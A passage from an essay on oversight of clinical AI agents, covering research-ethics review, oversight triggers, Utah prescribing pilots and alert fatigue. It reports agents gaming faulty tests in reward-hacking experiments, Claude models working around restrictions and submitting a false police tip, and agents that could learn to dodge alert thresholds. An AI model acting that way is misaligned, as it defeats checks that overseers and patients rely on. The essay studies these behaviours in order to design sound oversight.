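### The same departure everywhere

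Around twenty patients underwent Paolo Macchiarini's windpipe operations over seven years. An AI agent running in 200 hospitals, each with one eligible patient a day, would reach twenty patients in under three hours. If its departure from human practice raised mortality from 35% to 40%, about ten more patients would die every day.

The same scale could help researchers test the rule. In 15 days, these 200 hospitals would treat more than the roughly 2,900 patients a sepsis trial needs. But if all of them switched at once, researchers could compare their patients only with those treated earlier. If 100 switched and 100 waited, researchers might have an answer within weeks, allowing some extra time for differences between hospitals. The developer could then withdraw the rule everywhere in an afternoon. Cancer doctors took most of a decade to get a reliable answer on transplants, and longer to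 stop performing them.

Hatherley and Sparrow (2025), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, examine the ethical problems that arise when medical AI changes over time or differs from place to place. Copies of an agent that keep learning do so from different patients and records, so two hospitals that installed the same agent may end up with different ones. Developers can prevent this by pooling the data, but a single model may suit the largest group of patients best. Some patients could then get worse care after an update trained partly on their own records.

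### How accepted cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up departures from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Their instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

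When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

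Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap may exist because certain problems were easier to cheat on. Other experiments changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
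| An "accepted" label on a cheat that an honest agent had warned about | 20% | 82% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| The same, but a new agent took over with only written notes | 32% | 39% |

Rejecting the cheats helped less than one would hope, because other agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat.

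In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread. Spread also depends on the model. Most experiments used a single model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

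These agents broke an explicit rule in a task they couldn't otherwise pass, which is very different from a doctor's judgement about a drug. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, acceptance seems to have made a practice look established without adding any evidence, much as court victories and insurance mandates did for breast cancer transplants. A warning worked far better before acceptance than after it.

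Norms based on custom are particularly hard to apply to AI agents. If a thousand copies of an agent adopt a treatment that departs from standard practice, or a thousand agents copy it from one another, they aren't a responsible body of opinion as a thousand doctors might be, because they may all reflect a single judgement. And if their decisions go into the records that train the next reference policy, the treatment will become standard practice simply because agents used it often.

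### Is an exploring agent doing research?

*Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues, 2024) argues that using a medical AI system that keeps learning from its patients is usually research, because the initial training was research and later training is the same process with new data. The patient rarely benefits from this further training, since a fixed version of the system would treat them just as well today. Later patients benefit from a more accurate model, and that improvement looks a lot like generalizable knowledge.

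They also point to divided loyalties. A manufacturer whose product improves with use has a reason to encourage its use on people who don't need it, especially people with rare conditions, whose data are the most valuable. They make an exception for a device that learns only to benefit its wearer, such as an implant that gets better at predicting one person's seizures.

One objection to requiring ethics review is that doctors also learn from every patient without it. A hospital might also argue that its agent is only improving local care. The US Department of Health and Human Services says that a hospital group isn't doing research when it adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then checks whether errors fell. Hospitals already classify some AI projects this way. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a pilot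 of note-writing software that went ahead as performance improvement, without ethics committee approval. *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* reports that institutions in Britain disagree about whether auditing a clinical AI system is research, routine care or something else.

Sparrow and colleagues accept that the "quality improvement" label is more plausible when a system learns from one hospital's patients to improve that hospital's care, and that it can be hard to say what hypothesis a neural network is testing. So it is arguable whether the label fits an agent that merely learns from whatever happens.

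Deliberate exploration is different because the agent gives a patient a treatment partly to find out what it does. Such a treatment doesn't meet the Belmont Report's requirement that practice be designed "solely" for the patient. Some exploring agents are explicitly programmed to learn, with a bonus for trying things whose results are uncertain. Using such an agent on patients to improve the care of others fits the definition of research better than many things that ethics committees review.

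Official guidance is consistent with this. NIH's *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), written for the agency's own staff, lists four questions about a quality improvement project and classifies the project as research if the answer to any of them is yes. Two of the questions are whether the project randomly assigns people to groups to compare them, and whether it uses treatments that neither consensus nor evidence supports. HHS likewise says that introducing an untested treatment may be research if part of the purpose is to collect scientific evidence on how well it works.

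The best argument against requiring review only for agents that learn is that a company could avoid the ethics committee by switching the learning off. Many companies already do so to avoid seeking new FDA approval, according to *Who moved my scan?*. Under such a rule, a fixed agent that gave every patient an unproven treatment could count as innovative practice, while one that gave it to a random tenth of patients and compared the results would need review. Critics of the Belmont rule made the same complaint about surgeons and blood pressure studies.

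That seems a good reason to review the fixed agent too, rather than exempt the exploring one. Exploration could also continue if it were classed as research. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* points out that some early-stage drug trials have used a learning algorithm for more than thirty years. In these trials, a statistical model updates as results come in and helps decide what the next patients receive. Sparrow and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which a few devices learn under research rules and the others receive the results.

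### A second drug, started early

Suppose a patient in septic shock is receiving norepinephrine, and an agent recommends adding vasopressin now. Clinicians add it at this point for 5% of similar patients, while the agent would add it for all of them.

| Norm | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Belmont | No ethics review if the only aim is to help this patient. Review if the agent also varies the timing to learn which works better |
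| Helsinki | If early use counts as unproven: inadequate approved options, no trial the patient could join, expert advice, consent and a record of the result |
| Negligence law | Responsible doctors who would support early use for good reasons, and a discussion of the alternatives if the patient is able to have one |
| IDEAL, adapted from surgery | Agreement on which patients should get the drug early, then a randomised trial before wide use, with ethics review of both studies |
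| KL budget of 1 nat | Early vasopressin for at most 56% of such patients |
| Precedent rule | Nothing, because clinicians have done this before |

The Helsinki conditions don't fit this case well. The doctor must first find the approved options inadequate, but the agent advises giving vasopressin before norepinephrine has clearly failed. A doctor could argue that vasopressin is a familiar drug and only the timing is in doubt, in which case the paragraph on unproven treatments may not apply.

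Negligence law is probably the easiest to satisfy, provided these doctors can explain their choice, because one doctor in twenty is a much larger minority than the spinal specialists were. Saying "the model recommended it" would explain little. A court would want to know why earlier treatment might help this patient and how the doctor assessed the risks.

The KL budget forces the agent to treat similar patients differently. Always starting vasopressin would take 3 nats, so an agent with 1 nat gives it to 56% of these patients now and makes the rest wait, in effect by lottery. That is hard to justify to the patients, but a lottery with known odds is also what researchers need for a fair comparison. If the hospital decided to use the lottery for that purpose, it would be doing research and would need approval.

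The precedent rule depends on how someone describes the event. Early vasopressin has many precedents, but its use in a patient who takes a particular new medicine may have none, in which case a sufficiently cautious agent would leave the decision to a mentor. The rule places almost no restraint on early vasopressin in general. After 500 precedents, the Golden Handcuffs guarantee would still hold the agent back only if its designers had set the imagined penalty about 40,000 times higher than they needed to stop the first use.

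Suppose the developer wants to install the agent in 200 hospitals. The number of patients doesn't affect whether the treatment counts as practice under Belmont, and a court would still consider each injured patient separately. A per-decision KL budget would also stay the same. Only IDEAL would require the developer to run a trial before going from a few patients to thousands. The software might need approval as a medical device, but if it had that, and the doctors using it meant only to help their patients, all 200 hospitals could start on the same day without asking an ethics committee.

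## What oversight should a departure trigger?

A hospital can't use a single measure to decide which of an agent's departures need oversight, so a workable scheme has to combine several. A clinician should review any unusual or unprecedented decision, and the harm it could do should determine whether the review happens before or after the agent acts. If the agent repeats the departure, a committee should take over the review. The scheme protects patients only if reviewers have time to think and the agent can't bypass them.

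A *trigger* is a condition that, when met, requires some form of oversight. Five candidates come up often: distance from past practice, absence of precedent, irreversibility, severity and repetition.

### Distance from past practice

Statistical distance is the easiest trigger to automate. Whenever the agent chooses an action, a program can look up that action's probability under the reference policy and flag the decision if the probability is below, say, 1%.

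The threshold has to be set carefully because clinicians make rare choices too. The AI Clinician chose among 25 combinations of doses. If 20 of them each had a 0.9% probability of being chosen by clinicians for some kind of patient, a trigger that flags choices with a probability below 1% would flag 18% of clinicians' decisions for those patients. A better method is to run the trigger on clinicians' past decisions and adjust the threshold until it flags a tolerable share, such as 2%. If it then flags 10% of the agent's decisions, the agent is behaving differently from the clinicians.

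A trigger that examines single decisions misses changes in how often the agent does ordinary things. If clinicians prescribe antibiotics in 25% of bronchitis visits and an agent does so in 50%, none of the agent's individual decisions is unusual. Counting prescriptions would reveal the difference quickly. In 40 visits, clinicians would prescribe about 10 antibiotics, with a standard deviation of 2.7, and the agent would prescribe about 20. But a cut to 5%, which could be an improvement, would also look abnormal, so a person would still have to judge the change.

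Zhao recommends monitoring patients' outcomes, how often a policy takes each action and how often clinicians overrule it. If these drift materially, the hospital should review the policy, retest it or return to an earlier version.

Distance can't detect harmful customs, such as prescribing encainide in 1988. It is also unreliable for patients unlike those in the records.

### Absence of precedent

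A trigger for unprecedented events is better suited to unfamiliar patients, such as the one taking a medicine newer than the clinic's records. A program can search the records for a match almost instantly, but whether it finds one depends on how detailed the description is, as with early vasopressin. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a billion combinations, so with that much detail nearly every patient is unprecedented.

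One solution is to list the kinds of novelty that matter. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has run a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 medicines that the system may renew. They form 18,336 possible pairs, few enough for a program to check them all against past records and flag any patient who takes a pair the records don't contain.

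This trigger misses dangerous decisions with plenty of precedent. Doctronic's renewal list includes flecainide, one of the two drugs that more than doubled the death rate among heart attack survivors in the CAST trial. Doctors still prescribe it for some rhythm disorders, mostly in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. Renewing it is therefore familiar, but a renewal could be fatal if the patient has had a heart attack since the last prescription. Doctronic's system has to ask about new medical events before each renewal, which should catch this if the patient answers accurately.

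### Irreversibility

A mistake is irreversible in practice if the harm happens before anyone can notice and undo it. That depends partly on the review schedule. In the final phase of Doctronic's pilot, physicians will review 5–10% of renewals each month. A patient who received a wrong 30-day renewal just after one review could take every pill before the next one.

Irreversibility is the best reason to require approval before the agent acts, since a later review can't undo the harm to the patient. This trigger also works for the first departure, when nobody has data on how it turns out. It misses small, reversible harms that add up over many patients. For example, a rash from a needless antibiotic clears up, but the resistant bacteria that the drug encourages may spread.

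An agent's decision to do nothing should trigger the same scrutiny as any other choice, though omissions are easy to overlook. Withholding a vasopressor from a patient in septic shock, for example, can be as final as giving the wrong dose.

A program can't reliably work out from old records which actions are reversible, because the records don't show what somebody could still have undone. Clinicians could sort the possible actions in advance by how reversible they are, from skin creams to long-acting injections to operations. That is manageable for an agent that picks from a short list, but much harder for one that can do anything a person can do on a computer.

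### Severity of the worst outcome

Irreversible harms range from a small scar to death, so a hospital also needs to consider how bad the outcome could be. But a trigger based on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, would flag almost everything. Ibuprofen, for example, is on Doctronic's list and occasionally causes fatal bleeding.

Multiplying severity by probability is the obvious improvement, but the probabilities that matter most are tiny, and those are the hardest to estimate from records. If none of 3,000 patients died, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below about one in 1,000.

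Two AI pilots overseen by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy list circumstances in which the system may not proceed. Doctronic's system may not renew prescriptions for controlled substances. Legion's must stop if a patient reports suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or asks to speak to a person. Such lists are easy to check automatically, but they cover only dangers that somebody thought of.

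Zhao warns developers against representing such exclusions only as large negative rewards, because an agent may accept a penalty if it expects enough reward elsewhere. If the prescribing software rejects the order, the agent cannot place it, however much reward it expects.

### Repetition of the same departure

An agent's first departure may be a reasonable judgement about one patient, but by the fiftieth it is following a new treatment policy, and somebody should ask whether that policy works. Requiring a review when a departure is repeated would catch the doctor who gives a nerve drug to two hundred coughing patients, but it would come too late to protect the first patient.

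Copies of an agent can all write to one log, which makes repetition easier to count than it is among surgeons. How soon review begins depends on whether uses are counted at each hospital or across all of them. Suppose the agent runs in 200 hospitals that each have one eligible patient a day, and the trigger requires review at the tenth use. If each hospital counts separately, about 2,000 patients will receive the treatment before any review begins. If the developer counts across all the hospitals, the tenth use comes in little more than an hour.

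The program also has to recognise the same departure when its details change. If an agent raises a dose by 10% two weeks in a row, the program should compare the latest dose with the clinicians' original practice rather than with the previous week's dose.

### From a log entry to a halt

The possible responses differ in how much they delay the agent and how many people they involve.

| Response | What happens | A suitable case |
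|---|---|---|
| Log | Software records the decision, how common it is and the agent's stated reasons | A cough remedy that clinicians choose for 3% of similar patients |
| Notify | A clinician hears about it soon after the agent acts | An unusual choice of skin cream |
| Ask first | The agent waits for a clinician's approval | A familiar remedy for a patient on a new medicine |
| Committee review | Independent reviewers decide whether the departure may continue, and for whom | The tenth use of the same unusual treatment |
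| Controlled trial | Researchers compare the departure with usual care | A promising treatment that the developer wants to use in 200 hospitals |
| Halt | The agent stops the departure, or stops work altogether | Unexplained deaths, or evidence that the agent bypassed a check |

Logging takes almost no effort, and the other responses depend on it. Notifying the clinician helps only if they still have time to act, so the message has to arrive well before the harm would.

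Asking a clinician first is a practical version of the mentor queries in the earlier proofs, except that the patient is waiting for the answer. In septic shock the answer must come within minutes, and the software needs a rule for when nobody replies. Falling back on standard care is usually sensible. A committee can't meet at such short notice, but it can decide about a whole class of cases at once. The trial corresponds to the assessment stage of IDEAL and the fifth rung of Zhao's evidence ladder.

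Anyone who sees a serious problem should be able to halt a departure without first proving that it caused harm. If the alarm is false, patients go without a possibly useful treatment for a few days. Shutting down the whole agent needs more preparation, because it may be adjusting a patient's vasopressor dose at the time. A safe shutdown stops new decisions and transfers current patients to clinicians who are expecting them.

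Early vasopressin is an example of how the triggers would combine. Clinicians start it this early in 5% of similar patients, so it isn't rare enough to set off a 1% distance trigger, and it has many precedents. But a mistake could contribute to a death within hours, so the agent should ask a doctor first. Once approvals from several doctors add up to ten patients, a committee reviews the results. Ten patients are too few to show whether the drug saves lives, but enough to show that the agent's advice is changing practice, so this is a good time to plan a trial.

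### Oversight that loosens in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI in regulated work by temporarily waiving some state rules. Its prescribing pilots adjust oversight mainly according to how many patients a system has handled. Doctronic's agreement sets out one oversight schedule, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes another for Nolla Health, whose pilot runs until October 2027.

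| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing existing prescriptions | First prescriptions and refills of acne creams and other topical treatments |
| A physician approves each decision | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th, with daily reviews |
| Long-term review | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

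Nolla's system has little room to depart from practice. It uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from treatment pathways approved beforehand. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. The system could still choose the wrong approved pathway for a patient.

The early stages are good at finding common faults but much worse at finding rare ones. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000. It has a 90% chance of making none in its first 100 patients and a 61% chance of making none in its first 500. Even among Doctronic's 1,250 fully reviewed patients, there would be a 29% chance of no such mistake. If the system later handled 10,000 renewals a month and made ten of these mistakes, a 5% sample would include at least one of them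 in only about 40% of months.

Both pilots also rely on agreement between the system and physicians. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of its AI in 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them. A regulator that counted every disagreement as an error by the AI would therefore attribute many clinicians' errors to it. A high agreement rate shows that the system rarely departs from practice, but it is little evidence of whether those departures are good.

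Utah at least assesses the risk of each disagreement. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that no disagreement was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. At that point, a physician or other licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

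In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every renewal is a clinical decision because the patient may have side effects, new conditions or a drug that no longer works.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) declined the next day. The department explained that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, a physician was approving every renewal, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks.

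That is a good answer about the first phase, but a weaker one to the board's broader worry about renewals without a physician's authorisation. The department said later phases would begin only if earlier ones showed consistent safety, but by the calculation above, 250 patients are too few to show much about rare errors. The state invited the board to help assess future pilots, and Nolla worked with the board before its own launch.

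Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of the company, so a lack of reports is only modest evidence of safety. Contacting a sample of patients a few weeks after a renewal would be more informative.

Utah also can't settle whether the renewals pilot complies with federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. But Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission.

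### Approving changes in advance

Experience with one version of an agent may not apply to the next. Doctronic's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into training, but it doesn't mention restarting the count of reviewed patients after an update. An updated system could therefore reach the final phase based on reviews of an earlier version.

The FDA addresses this problem with *predetermined change control plans*. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let a skin-care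 system retrain on pictures from new phones if it stays accurate for every skin tone, but not let it start treating severe acne.

Under the plan, the manufacturer must set the pass mark before seeing the results. The plan can't cover changes nobody foresaw, which probably include the most interesting departures. A plan that compared each version only with the previous one would also allow slow drift, as repeatedly resetting the reference does in training.

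These plans apply only to software that the FDA reviews, a category that shrank in January 2026 when the agency relaxed its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Goodman and Morgan (2026) write in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting.

Hospitals could apply the idea to departures in treatment. A committee might allow an agent to recommend vasopressin early for at most 50 patients, within a stated range of blood pressures and norepinephrine doses. The agent would then have to stop until the committee had seen the outcomes. The clinicians on duty would still approve each dose, but the committee would already have decided calmly whether the agent could make such recommendations at all.

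### Graded alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested graded alerts in the opposite direction, with an AI system checking clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A language model read the clinician's notes at several points in each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant it had found no problem, yellow offered advice the clinician could choose to read, and red warned of a possible danger. The clinician had to read a red warning before continuing, but always made the final decision.

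Independent physicians then rated a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without them.

The software alone seems to have achieved little at first. In the early weeks, clinicians ended 35–40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the software showed them the warnings. Managers then coached the clinicians who could see the warnings and tracked how they responded. That group's rate fell to about 20%, while the rate in the comparison group, whose warnings were hidden, stayed near 40%.

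The benefit to patients is less certain. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the alert group said they were no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The raters also relied on written notes, and clinicians with alerts may have written fuller notes as well as giving better care. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, ran the study with Penda.

Even so, the results support grading alerts instead of interrupting staff in the same way for every concern. They also suggest that hospitals have to manage how staff respond, because installing a trigger doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it.

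### Seventeen hours a day

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and its triggers flag 2% of them for review. At five minutes each, the 200 reviews would take nearly 17 hours a day, which is full-time work for two clinicians.

To estimate the benefit to the hospital, suppose also that 10 of the day's decisions are seriously wrong, the triggers flag 8 of them, and reviewers recognise every mistake in the decisions they review.

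| Decisions reviewed | Number a day | Hours of work | Serious mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 833 | 10 |
| Flagged 2% | 200 | 17 | 8 |
| Random 5% | 500 | 42 | 0.5 on average |

A busy service can't stay long in the first phase of a Utah pilot, because reviewing every decision would take more than a hundred clinicians. Good triggers find far more mistakes per hour than a random sample does, but only the random sample can find the mistakes that the triggers miss. If reviewers also checked 50 unflagged decisions a day, they would take about 100 days on average to find one such mistake.

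The assumption that reviewers recognise every mistake is far too optimistic. Of the 200 flagged decisions, 192 are acceptable, so a reviewer who approved them all without reading them would be right 96% of the time. People who see mostly false alarms tend to stop paying attention, which is called *alert fatigue*. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug-safety alerts in hospital and clinic software and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, which contributes to the fatigue.

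*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Requiring a clinician to approve an agent's prescriptions may therefore be a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

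A hospital can reduce both problems with extra work. Reviewers could write down their own choice before seeing the agent's, which takes longer but gives an independent opinion. The hospital could also plant recommendations it knows are wrong, as airport security services insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers approve half the planted mistakes, and real ones at the same rate, they stop only 4 of the 8 mistakes that the triggers flag each day. Without such a test, managers would know that the reviews were finished on time but not how many mistakes they missed.

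### Licensing the agent

The licensing proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would also loosen oversight as an agent gains experience, moving it from exams to supervised work and then to a licence for limited tasks. Penn LDI adds that an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department would run the scheme. Congress would create the office, fund it with fees from developers, and make its certification binding on the states. Bergman wants the review to cover each setting where a hospital or clinic uses the agent, because a model that is safe in one may not be safe in another.

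A license of this kind would limit some departures, since the agent would have to hand over any case outside its licensed tasks. But it would do little to limit unusual choices within those tasks. An agent licensed to treat bronchitis could recommend something no clinician has ever prescribed for bronchitis and still be within its scope, so the hospital would also need its own triggers for oversight.

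Passing an exam also does not show that an agent will hand over difficult cases. Goodman and Morgan accept that AI does extremely well on medical exams, but say it is much worse at recognising uncertainty and knowing when to ask for help. An examiner could test for this by including questions that no candidate should answer without more information, and failing any agent that answered them confidently.

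The proposal may also be hardest to carry out where it is most needed. Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The clinic would need someone to supervise the agent during its trial period, and someone to see patients if the regulator suspends its licence. When a hospital suspends one doctor, colleagues can usually cover, but suspending an agent could leave many clinics without their main source of care on the same day, so regulators might hesitate to do it.

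Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who also favours treating clinical AI like a human clinician, thinks Utah's renewals pilot already amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license". He advises states to set clear standards and not let developers dictate the terms. Utah's approach was in between. Doctronic wrote the safety protocol that became part of its agreement, and the state says outside medical reviewers suggested many changes, some of which never made it into the pilot.

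### Whether the agent will stop

Many of these schemes rely on the agent to notice that it has met a trigger. Goodman and Morgan call this "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which the AI acts alone and people step in for difficult cases. They compare the human to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay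 in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

These cases came to light because something went wrong, so they don't show how often the models stop when they should, which may be nearly always. But a hospital that told an agent to "ask a clinician before doing anything unusual" would also be relying on the model to stop, and it might not learn of a failure for months. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which works whether or not a model stops when it should.

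The important triggers should therefore run outside the agent. A separate program can calculate how unusual an order is, and the pharmacy's software can reject any order that lacks a required clinician's approval. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log. Doctronic's pilot has some checks of this kind. The system compares each request with a national prescription database and sends the case to a clinician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. Pharmacists see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to a physician. Other checks are less independent, such as the company's use of a language model to review every conversation.

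An agent's own reports are still useful. Someone should review any decision the agent flags, but the hospital can conclude very little from the absence of a report.

Developers should also avoid training an agent to minimise alerts, because it may learn to avoid triggering them without making patients any safer. If it is penalised for every action flagged as having a probability below 1%, it may learn to choose actions with a probability of 1.1%. If large dose changes trigger a review, it may learn to make two smaller ones instead.

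### Someone in particular

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) examined why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably fix this, but naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

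The experiments involved software agents, so they are only indirect evidence about hospitals. But a prescription renewal in Utah passes through a similar chain. The system can leave a mistake for a physician to catch, the physician can assume the pharmacist will catch it, and the pharmacist can assume somebody has already checked.

Doctronic's agreement makes this worse in one respect, because the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, without direct contact with the patient. The named prescriber may therefore have little professional reason to check the prescription.

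The companies remain liable. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to use its terms of service to limit its legal liability for physical harm. An injured patient can therefore sue, but the contract doesn't determine who reads the alerts. A hospital needs a named clinician on every shift to read them, with enough free time to investigate and the authority to halt the agent without asking the company first.
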